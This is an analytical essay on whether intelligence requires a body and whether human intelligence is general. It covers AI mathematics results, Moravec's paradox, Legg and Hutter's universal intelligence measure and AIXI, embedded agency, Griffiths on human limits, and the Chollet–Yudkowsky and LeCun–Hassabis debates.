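Current AI systems without bodies do very well at some of the hardest intellectual work. djbinder's analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the preceding six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

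Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This gives no support to the suspicion that AI is mainly good at trying huge numbers of cases until it finds one that disproves a conjecture.

Mathematics is an interesting test because some researchers think that it, too, depends on the body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas out of physical experience, such as collecting objects into piles or walking along a path. They may be right about how people developed these ideas, but an AI system with no such experience can now prove theorems that people had tried and failed to prove. It either learned what it needed from human writing or found another way to do mathematics.

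Mathematics suits such systems unusually well for two reasons. Nearly all of it is already written down, so text leaves little out, and a computer can check proofs, so a system can practise indefinitely and learn from its failures. In this respect the system resembles the walking kitten more than the riding one, since it acts and finds out what happens. This feedback does not make it embodied in the sense used by Fellous and colleagues, who require a body with physical constraints that interacts with the physics of its world. A proof checker has no physics. Treating the proof checker as an environment, and the system as therefore embodied, would make it much easier to defend the claim that intelligence needs a body, but the claim would then be about feedback rather than bodies.

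People who think AI still lacks important abilities do not always have the body in mind. In January 2026, according to Kahn, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. He wanted them to learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. He also thought it would be much harder for AI to come up with breakthrough conjectures than to prove other people's. None of these requires a body by definition, though someone might argue that a body is the best way to get them.

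### Moravec's paradox and the missing household robot

Moravec's paradox, which he described in 1988, is that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He put this down to evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning.

The machines of 2026 fit the observation fairly well. According to Kahn, LeCun complained in January that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. LeCun thinks language models succeeded because language is easy. By the end of the year, AI had helped settle dozens of famous mathematical problems, which made the contrast with tasks like clearing a table even sharper.

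Moravec's explanation fits less well. Hearing and sight are very old abilities, yet neural networks learned to transcribe speech and recognise photographs years before they could do research in mathematics. If older abilities were harder for machines, the order should have been reversed.

The supply of data explains the pattern better. The internet is full of text, photographs and recorded speech, but it contains almost no record of what a hand feels and does as it picks up a wet glass. Physical mistakes also do more damage. A checker can reject a thousand bad proofs without any harm done, but a robot that drops a thousand glasses breaks many of them, and someone has to clean up. If this explanation is right, household robots are late because they lack practice, and engineers could provide it without waiting for hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

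The paradox also depends partly on which examples people choose. They notice when a machine beats a grandmaster but cannot fold a shirt, and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Nobody has drawn up a fair sample of tasks and checked how often the paradox holds, so it is safer to treat it as a warning than as a law.

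One of LeCun's last projects at Meta shows how little practice a robot might need. V-JEPA 2, a model Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then control an arm of the same kind to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never encountered. Much like the riding kittens, it learned almost entirely by watching, and even the 62 hours recorded movements that other arms had made. The result suggests that a system can learn part of what it would learn from having a body by using recordings of other bodies, although moving a cup is far easier than running a household.

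### A verdict on each of the four claims

The claim that nothing without a body can be intelligent is probably false. Dreyfus thought that no digital computer following rules could be intelligent, and Roli and colleagues thought that no algorithm could have mathematical insight. The mathematics AI systems did in 2026 is very hard to reconcile with either view. Systems without bodies may still always fail at some large group of tasks unrelated to movement, but a defender of the claim should now be able to name such a group. Mathematics is a single field, so success there is weaker evidence than success on a broad test.

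The human studies cannot settle whether anything can become intelligent without a body, because every participant had one, but they do make it less plausible that any particular sense or limb is essential. The machines are better evidence. They suggest that a learner does not need a body of its own if it can learn from the writings of people who have bodies. Many current models have trained on more than text, though, so text alone may not account for everything they can do. No experiment so far has come close to testing whether intelligence could develop with no embodied creature anywhere in its history.

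The body matters to the details of human-like intelligence, but it is doubtful that such intelligence requires a body. Blind people sort animals by colour differently from sighted people, and language models differ from people most on movement, which is roughly what Chalmers's view of sensory concepts would predict. But blind people have human intelligence, so a mind can have it while lacking a good deal of sensory knowledge. Some of the differences between models and people also shrink when the models get more information. A difference that remained after a model had received everything people can report about their senses would be much better evidence that the body itself matters.

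**Nothing can act well in the physical world without a body and practice.** This claim has the most support. The findings on kittens and on people who struggled to recognise moving dots both support it, as does the absence of household robots, although each has another possible explanation. A machine needs some device to act with, but how much it must practise with that device is less clear. V-JEPA 2 suggests that watching others can replace much of that practice. There is therefore good reason to expect a language model to be clumsy on its first day controlling a robot, but much less reason to expect it to still be clumsy after a few weeks of training.

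## Using an idealised agent in place of humans

Most of the evidence about what intelligence requires comes from people, or from machines that learned from people's writing. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that applied equally to dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. IQ scores don't meet that requirement because they only rank people against other people. Tests for animals are also biased, because the people who design them can overlook differences between species. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. The formula in *Universal Intelligence* therefore mentions no species. Anyone who accepts it can compare a machine with the best possible agent instead of with a person.

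### The formula

The formula treats intelligence as a total score over a huge set of games. In each game, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent might not understand an explanation of its goal. Nobody can explain a trick to a dog in words, but people can teach it one by giving it treats. The score is

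Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for picking the next action given everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It fixes how likely each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far.
- Σ means adding up over every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards never total more than 1.
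- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

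There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces this series for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, which suggests to Legg and Hutter that using the razor well is part of being intelligent.

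*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series is weak support for the razor, because people answer 10 partly from knowing how puzzle-setters think, and the simplest answer may be right less often outside puzzles. But anyone who rejects the razor needs another way to weight the environments.

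To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that remembers its last few moves and looks for patterns in what has been rewarded. The other is a superb chess program that presses buttons at random when it isn't playing chess.

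| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.325. The chess program scores 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.001, or about 0.188, with almost none of it coming from perfect chess. These figures are invented, and real environments would need much longer programs. But Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue can do only one thing.

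Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention humans, but the reasoning behind it draws on ideas about human intelligence. They started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists, who were mostly writing about people. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, stressed adapting to circumstances, and Robert Sternberg stressed achieving what you want in life. Legg and Hutter kept what the definitions had in common: an individual who pursues goals and has to learn about unfamiliar surroundings. Their main argument that the formula measures intelligence is that its parts match these ideas. So if the human case is a misleading guide to intelligence in general, the formula may be wrong in the same way.

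Legg and Hutter do not assume that people would score well on their measure. A person should manage the simplest environments easily, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter think some learning programs might even outscore people, which bears on the debate over whether human intelligence is general at all.

### The agent with the highest score

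To do well in an unknown environment, an agent has to predict what will happen there. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every possible program and gives each one a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains these weights by imagining a computer that runs programs written by tossing coins, where any particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up. As data arrive, the method discards programs that don't match them and predicts the next item by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8. If "add two" takes 10 bits and a longer formula that gives 58 next takes 40, then 10 outweighs 58 by 2³⁰ to one, or about a billion to one.

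Hutter's agent AIXI (the letters AI and the Greek letter xi) adds choice to prediction. At each turn it does three things.

1. It keeps every program that fits its whole history of actions, observations and rewards, weighted by length.
2. It works out what those programs predict for every possible course of future action.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way.

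AIXI has the highest possible Υ, because it maximises exactly what the formula adds up.

No computer can run the idealised agent in full, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A computer could therefore never be sure it had found the shortest program that describes an environment, because a shorter one might still be running. It could only produce estimates that improve with time. Even without this difficulty, planning would be hopeless in practice, because with ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ sequences. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes turning the formula into a practical test as "not straightforward".

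An agent with the highest score can also do badly on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. An agent that started out knowing a lot about roads would drive much better, though it would do worse at tasks unrelated to driving. People are more like that agent than like AIXI, because evolution prepared them for the world they are born into.

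### The choice of reference machine

An agent's score also depends on which computer runs the programs. Suppose the reference machine in the toy case is built for chess, so that chess takes 1 bit and the two button games take 4 and 5. The chess program's score then rises from 0.188 to 0.547 and the learner's falls from 0.325 to 0.081, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the machine, but thought this hardly mattered. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so switching machines adds at most the fixed length of a translation program. In prediction, a different machine therefore leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes, which matter less as the sequence gets longer. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit holds for AIXI, because an agent's choices affect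 what it finds out.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a reference machine that makes AIXI believe it will be punished for breaking a given rule. The rule can be any that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". On this machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI therefore starts out almost certain that the threat is real. It keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and while it obeys, it never discovers that the threat is false.

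If "do nothing" is replaced with a badly chosen rule, AIXI can score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. If the machine with the threat is also used to set the scores, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to allow only machines that can simulate some standard computer with a short translation program. This leaves open which computer should be the standard, and it might not exclude many machines. If AIXI ignores the threat only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the translation program needs no more than about ten bits. Another idea is to make the agent explore more, so that it tests such threats, but then it would have to try actions it has good reason to think disastrous.

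The formula therefore ranks agents objectively only after someone has chosen a machine. A sensible person would choose one that makes ordinary environments simple, and would probably judge what is ordinary by the world people live in. The ranking would then still depend partly on the human case, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

### Agents inside their world

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can touch him, so he never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, an "embedded" agent who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same materials as everything else, so the world can damage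 or alter her.

Unlike Emmy, AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI can represent a world in which the rewards stop after some event, or in which its actions no longer have their usual effects. But it can't represent the event as damage to itself, because its model of the world doesn't contain the computer it runs on. It therefore plans as if it will reason as well tomorrow as it does today. People can plan for their reasoning to get worse, as when someone going out drinking leaves the car keys with a friend.

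One might try to fix this by letting the agent reason about itself as part of the world, but self-knowledge can interfere with choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants as much money as possible and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. The problem arises with the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing."

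If the agent proved the sentence, it would take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a proof of a sentence would make the sentence true, then it can prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

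Demski and Garrabrant ask how people manage to take the $10. They also observe that mathematicians seem to have no special difficulty judging how likely an unproved statement is, although standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Humans are smaller than their world and can think about themselves, yet they still choose sensibly most of the time. This is a reason to study them even if they would score poorly on Legg and Hutter's formula.

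But people show only that some workable solution exists. They may rely on habits that would fail in situations they seldom meet, and they can't explain how they solve the problem. They are also no longer the only example, since an AI agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on is in Emmy's position too. Engineers built such agents without solving the theoretical problem, much as evolution produced people without solving it.

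Theorists have tried to make AIXI part of its world. In one version, reflective AIXI, the agent and its environments can consult an imaginary device called an oracle, which answers questions about programs, even programs that use the oracle. When a definite answer would cause a paradox, it answers at random. This lets the agent treat itself as the same kind of thing as its surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would improve itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and described the agent as a string of bits inside the computation that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this theory has enough assumptions to yield useful conclusions about intelligence.

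### Human traits that come from limits

Some human traits may exist because people, unlike AIXI, have limited memory and computing time. In 1956, Herbert Simon imagined an animal that needs only food, can see a short distance and can store some energy. It can avoid starving by finding a route to food that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. Simon called settling for such an option "satisficing".

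Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed this thought into a theory of how people should use a limited brain. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains the difference from the usual account of rationality. An idealised agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. A limited agent must also choose how much to think, so it should pick the computation c that gives the largest result for

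(expected value of the best action according to c) − cost(c)

Suppose a person can make a quick guess, which uses no resources and leads to a result worth 8, or think for ten minutes, which uses resources worth 3 and leads to a result worth 9. Guessing is better, by 8 to 6. If the same thinking used only 0.03 worth of a machine's resources, the machine would get 8.97 and ought to think. The person and the machine follow the same rule, but the person guesses and the machine thinks. A psychologist who ignored the resources used in thinking would record the guess as a mistake. Griffiths suggests that this is why people often seem irrational to psychologists but remarkably efficient to computer scientists.

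He traces human intelligence to three limits, one of which is time. People could not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger, and even a full life provides less than a million hours of experience. A limited life also makes it sensible to explore when young and use what you know when old, because new knowledge is worth less when there are fewer chances to use it.

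People are also limited to a single brain of fixed size, so it helps them to break problems into parts. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest people need around 50 moves, but they work towards subgoals, such as completing one side, and their methods fit in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have found some computer moves alien because they could not identify any goal that the moves served.

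The last limit is that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. In Griffiths's view, this is why they need language, teaching, writing, and institutions such as scientific journals. A program does not need a teacher if it can copy what another program has learned.

AI systems escape some of these limits and share others.

| Limit on people | What it helps to explain | AI systems |
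|---|---|---|
| A short life | Learning from few examples, exploring when young | Can train on more data than anyone could take in during many lifetimes, but may still have little data about a new user or a question in cosmology |
| One small brain | Subgoals, rules of thumb | Can add hardware, but still have to act in time and within a budget |
| No copying between brains | Language, teaching, writing | Can copy everything a trained model has learned, though separate agents often work together by sending messages |

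Griffiths writes that an agent with enough computing power would not need subgoals, because it could plan all the way to the final goal. That is true of AIXI, but few real machines have that much computing power. The best Go programs have much more computing power for their task than a person does, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so they still rely on learned estimates of who is winning instead of following every possible game to its end.

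The limits explain why certain traits are useful, but not why people have them when most other animals don't. As Griffiths notes, all vertebrates share these limits. A cat has a shorter life and a smaller brain than a human, and it can't copy its thoughts either, but cats haven't developed writing. So something else must explain how humans found these solutions.

A machine can also have one of these traits without the limit that causes it in humans. Humans need to learn quickly because their lives are short, but engineers can choose to give a program the same ability by training it on so many tasks that it learns a new one from a few examples. Griffiths compares this training to evolution, which prepared human brains to learn quickly.

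This makes it hard to know why a language model behaves like a person. Csaky lists context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, among the constraints on artificial agents. Agents working on long tasks often write notes for themselves, and Csaky predicts that these private notes will help with long-range planning if the agent has to keep them brief. A model may write notes because its memory is limited, or because it learned from people who wrote them. Researchers could test this by giving the same model a much longer context. If it stops writing notes, the limit was probably the cause, but if it continues when notes no longer help, it is more likely to be imitating people.

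A machine that faced all the human limits and had never learned from people would be a better test of Griffiths's theory. His example is a space probe, which has little power, must often act before instructions can arrive from Earth, and can send back only a little information. If he is right, such a probe should learn and plan somewhat as people do.

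## Deciding whether human intelligence is general

Human intelligence may not be general at all if it is mostly a set of solutions to human problems. The AI researcher François Chollet argued this in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He was disputing the idea that a machine slightly smarter than people would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, until people were far behind. Chollet thought intelligence depends on its situation, so improving a brain alone could not increase it very much.

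His mathematical reason was the no-free-lunch theorem, which he took to prove that general intelligence does not exist. He also wrote that human intelligence "is specialized in the problem of being human." He doubted that a human brain would survive for more than a few days in the body of an octopus, because it is built for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a head that moves. Finally, he argued that most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people.

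Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no free lunch theorem in 1997. They showed that, averaged over every possible problem, all methods of solving problems do equally well, so none beats random guessing.

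For example, suppose someone sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Two of them start with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails, and the same pattern holds for the other three opening pairs. So any rule for guessing the third flip is right for exactly four of the eight sequences.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial, and said that citing it to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky objects that the average counts every sequence equally. If all sequences were equally likely, a coin that had landed heads a thousand times in a row would still be as likely to land tails as heads on the next flip. Our world is much more regular. Physicists who measure the electron's charge get the same answer today as they did yesterday. A method that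 looks for regularities can therefore do well on nearly all the problems it is used on, and do badly only on problems that hardly ever come up.

### Better and worse ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky uses coins to show that one method can still be more general than another. His example is easier to follow with a score, where a predictor loses log₂(1/p) bits if it gave probability p to what happened. It loses 1 bit if it gave the outcome 50%, 2 bits if it gave it 25%, and nothing if it gave it 100%.

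The least general predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, no predictor can do better, and this one loses 0.84 bits a flip on average. But if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, its average loss is

0.07 × log₂(1/0.73) + 0.93 × log₂(1/0.27) ≈ 1.79 bits

Someone who knew nothing about the coin and said 50% every time would lose only 1 bit.

Laplace's rule of succession uses the flips so far to predict the next one. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2). This probability starts at 50%, and after 7 heads and 93 tails it is 8/102, or about 7.8%. By then the rule's loss is about 0.37 bits per flip, almost exactly the lowest possible for this coin.

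The rule counts heads and tails but doesn't use their order. If the sequence keeps alternating (HTHTHTHT...), the rule keeps predicting close to 50% and losing about 1 bit per flip. A person soon notices the pattern and then loses almost nothing.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTHTHT… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always says 73% | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
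| Laplace's rule, after many flips | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Laplace's rule plus a search for simple patterns | 0.84 | 0.37 | Almost 0 |

The last row describes an idealized person. Real people often see patterns in random flips, so they would probably predict an ordinary coin less well than Laplace's rule does, even though they can learn more kinds of sequence. Solomonoff induction would be more general still, but it can't be computed.

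Generality makes some predictions worse, as the theorem implies, but the difference can be very small. In a thousand flips of a fair coin, Laplace's rule loses a total of about a thousand bits, which is about 4 more than someone who says 50% every time. On the 7% coin, the predictor that can't learn loses about 1,400 bits more than Laplace's rule.

So the theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but it allows one that is good at most real-world problems. To judge how good people are, we need evidence about people, which the theorem does not provide.

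### A human brain in an octopus

Yudkowsky thinks the part of the human brain that controls movement might resemble either of two predictors. One always predicts 73% and can never learn. The other is a version of Laplace's rule that starts with counts of 72 heads and 26 tails. It also begins by predicting 73%, but a thousand flips of the 7% coin would lower its prediction to 13%, and more flips would lower it further. A brain like the second predictor would be clumsy in an octopus's body at first and would slowly improve. Nobody knows which predictor the brain resembles, because nobody has done the experiment.

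He also doubts that the answer matters much. People controlling an octopus-shaped robot from a console could experiment, take notes and write software to move its arms. People already drive cars and fly planes, which evolution never prepared them for. A person's reflexes may be much more specialised than their ability to work things out.

His other example is the Moon. People have walked on it and octopuses haven't, which he takes to show that people solve a more general problem. But the astronauts had to take air, water and warmth with them, and they depended on a huge number of engineers and centuries of physics. A person who grew up ten thousand years ago would have been as helpless there as an octopus. The Moon landings are good evidence that human civilisation can reach a wide range of goals, and Chollet's point was that people reach such goals mostly because of civilisation.

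### Children and apes

The importance of culture is easier to test than the importance of the octopus's body, because apes can live among people too. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations of why people can do so much more than apes. One is that a bigger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that people have special skills for learning from others, which appear early in life and give them access to what their group knows.

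Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children of that age can talk but haven't been to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of food while an experimenter moved the cups that hid it. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze. If a bigger brain helps with every kind of task, the children should have done better than the apes on both the physical and the social ones.

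| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying someone's solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues see these results as strong support for the cultural hypothesis. But the averages depend heavily on single tasks. Without the copying task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks shrinks from 38 points to about 20. The tie on the physical tasks is due largely to the stick task, which each participant tried only once. On the other three tasks about causes, such as using a rattle to tell which cup holds the food, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may actually be special in understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including the thoughts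 that cause other people's behaviour, which would be a fairly general ability.

It is also unclear how well the tasks measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes. The monkeys did about as well as the apes. Chimpanzees beat macaques only at tracking objects in space and using tools. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Since the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, they might easily miss a difference between chimpanzees and children. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the tests were designed to detect human skills, so they may underestimate both the abilities of other primates and the differences among them.

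Even so, the large difference in copying is hard to explain away. It fits Chollet's view that people get most of their abilities from other people. But it also counts against him, because an animal benefits little from culture if its brain can't absorb it. The apes had grown up in close contact with the humans who fed and cared for them, yet they copied a human's solution only about one time in ten.

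Learning from others is also an unusual specialisation, because it helps people acquire many other skills. A bee's skill at finding flowers helps it with that one task, whereas a child's skill at learning from others can help her to cook, play the violin or prove theorems, depending on who is around to learn from. If evolution specialised people for learning from others, their intelligence could be general because of it.

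### Children who grew up alone

Chollet's other evidence about culture comes from feral children, who spent their early years in the wild. He wrote that they effectively become animals and can no longer learn language after they return, though he admitted the evidence was scarce. It is also hard to interpret because some of these children may have had disabilities before they were lost or abandoned.

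Yudkowsky accepts the observation but rejects what Chollet infers from it. Human eyesight doesn't develop properly in a child who never sees light, yet the brain's visual system is not a blank slate. Light was always present as humans evolved, so genes that depended on it did no harm. He expects that if one child in ten had grown up in darkness, the eye would have evolved to send the brain made-up shapes to practise on. Children have also always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them.

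If that is right, feral children show that human brains need culture to develop, but not how much of human intelligence is contained in culture. They also tell us little about machines, since engineers can build things that animals never evolved, such as wheels, either because they gave no advantage or because evolution could not produce them.

### Go without human teachers

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a mind can do without human culture is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. People have built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no player could rediscover it alone and then beat professionals. AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero became far better than any person by playing against itself for three days, without using any human games.

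He asks why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass all human knowledge in the same way. He argues that humanity had no teachers either, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

Go is unusually easy to learn this way because its rules can be specified exactly, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and the winner is always clear. An AGI Zero learning medicine would have to wait to see whether its patients recovered. Humanity taught itself medicine, but this took thousands of years and many fatal mistakes. A machine might need far fewer trials, as Yudkowsky expects, but we can't infer how many from Go.

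The development of language models so far partly supports each view. They gained their breadth from an enormous amount of human writing, as one would expect from Chollet's view. But they didn't need a human childhood to absorb it, and they have since proved theorems that nobody had written down.

Even if intelligence depends on culture, machines could have a culture of their own. In Boaz (2017), *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that individuals rarely owe their influence to intelligence alone. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it was larger and faster than the real one.

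### LeCun and Hassabis

Eight years later, two of the best-known people in AI had much the same argument. Yann LeCun had disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a February 2025 talk in which he said his group preferred "advanced machine intelligence" because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He went further in December 2025 on The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people only think of themselves as general and that this is "simply an illusion". He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves.

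LeCun has also supported his view with a calculation. About a million nerve fibres lead out of each eye. If each is either on or off, a visual task, such as saying whether a cat is in view, amounts to giving a yes or a no to every possible pattern of a million ons and offs.

- With two fibres, there would be 4 patterns and 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks.
- With a million fibres, there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, and so 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks.
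- The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. If it takes 32 bits to describe each one, there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains.

Even if every one of those brains performed a different task, nearly all the possible tasks would be left over.

LeCun's calculation is correct, but by its standard everything is specialised. A computer with one bit of memory for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would also be unable to do nearly all of the tasks. Nobody has a use for those tasks, because almost all of them sort pictures into yes and no with no pattern, and the only way to describe such a task is to list the answer for each picture. Like Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem, LeCun's calculation is weakened by counting useless problems equally with useful ones.

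One of LeCun's thought experiments is more convincing. It involves a device that scrambles the fibres from the eye, always in the same way. No information is lost, but neighbouring points in the scene now arrive far apart. LeCun doubts that anyone could learn to see through such a device, because the brain's visual system mostly connects neighbouring points. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn equally well from scrambled and normal photographs. So people probably can't learn by eye something that a very basic program can, even though the scenes come from our own regular world. Scientists could solve the problem by writing a program that finds which points usually have similar brightness and puts them back next to each other. People can sometimes reason their way past the limits of their senses, as they could with the octopus robot.

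Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after Turing's mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

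Being an approximate Turing machine is too low a bar for general intelligence. A 1980s home computer also meets it, because it could run any program given enough time and memory, and nobody thinks it was intelligent. Running the right program is much easier than finding it. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that under those limits they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

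Hassabis's other argument is stronger. He thinks people's imperfect chess matters less than their having invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is a weak example because people invent games they can play and enjoy. Quantum mechanics is a better one because people worked it out even though they didn't choose how atoms behave. We would have no reason to expect that from an intelligence that was good only at what helped its ancestors survive.

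### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues proposed giving up general intelligence as the goal of AI research. They think a good definition must be achievable, be consistent with its own name and offer a way to measure progress. In their view, every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. A system that matches a well-educated adult wouldn't be general, because adults aren't general either. Doing well in every computable environment isn't achievable with finite resources. OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, would take an endless list of tests to measure.

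They would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. This is close to a definition Chollet proposed in 2019, but Chollet wanted to compare machines with people and still used the word "general".

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that generality isn't achievable because a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks can devote almost no energy to each. That would be true if the tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns algebra has already learned part of physics, economics and engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that tasks can also interfere with each other. How often each happens is an empirical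 question.

SAI also has its own problem, which is how to weigh different tasks. Suppose one system learns any board game in an hour but needs ten years to learn nursing, while another needs a week for a game and a year for nursing. Which is more adaptable depends on how much games and nursing count. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks beyond human ability to those with "utility", without defining the word. They say the exact definition hardly affects their argument, but it greatly affects the measurement. If utility means what people will pay for, human needs determine which machine is the most intelligent, and the new term, like the old one, is centred on people.

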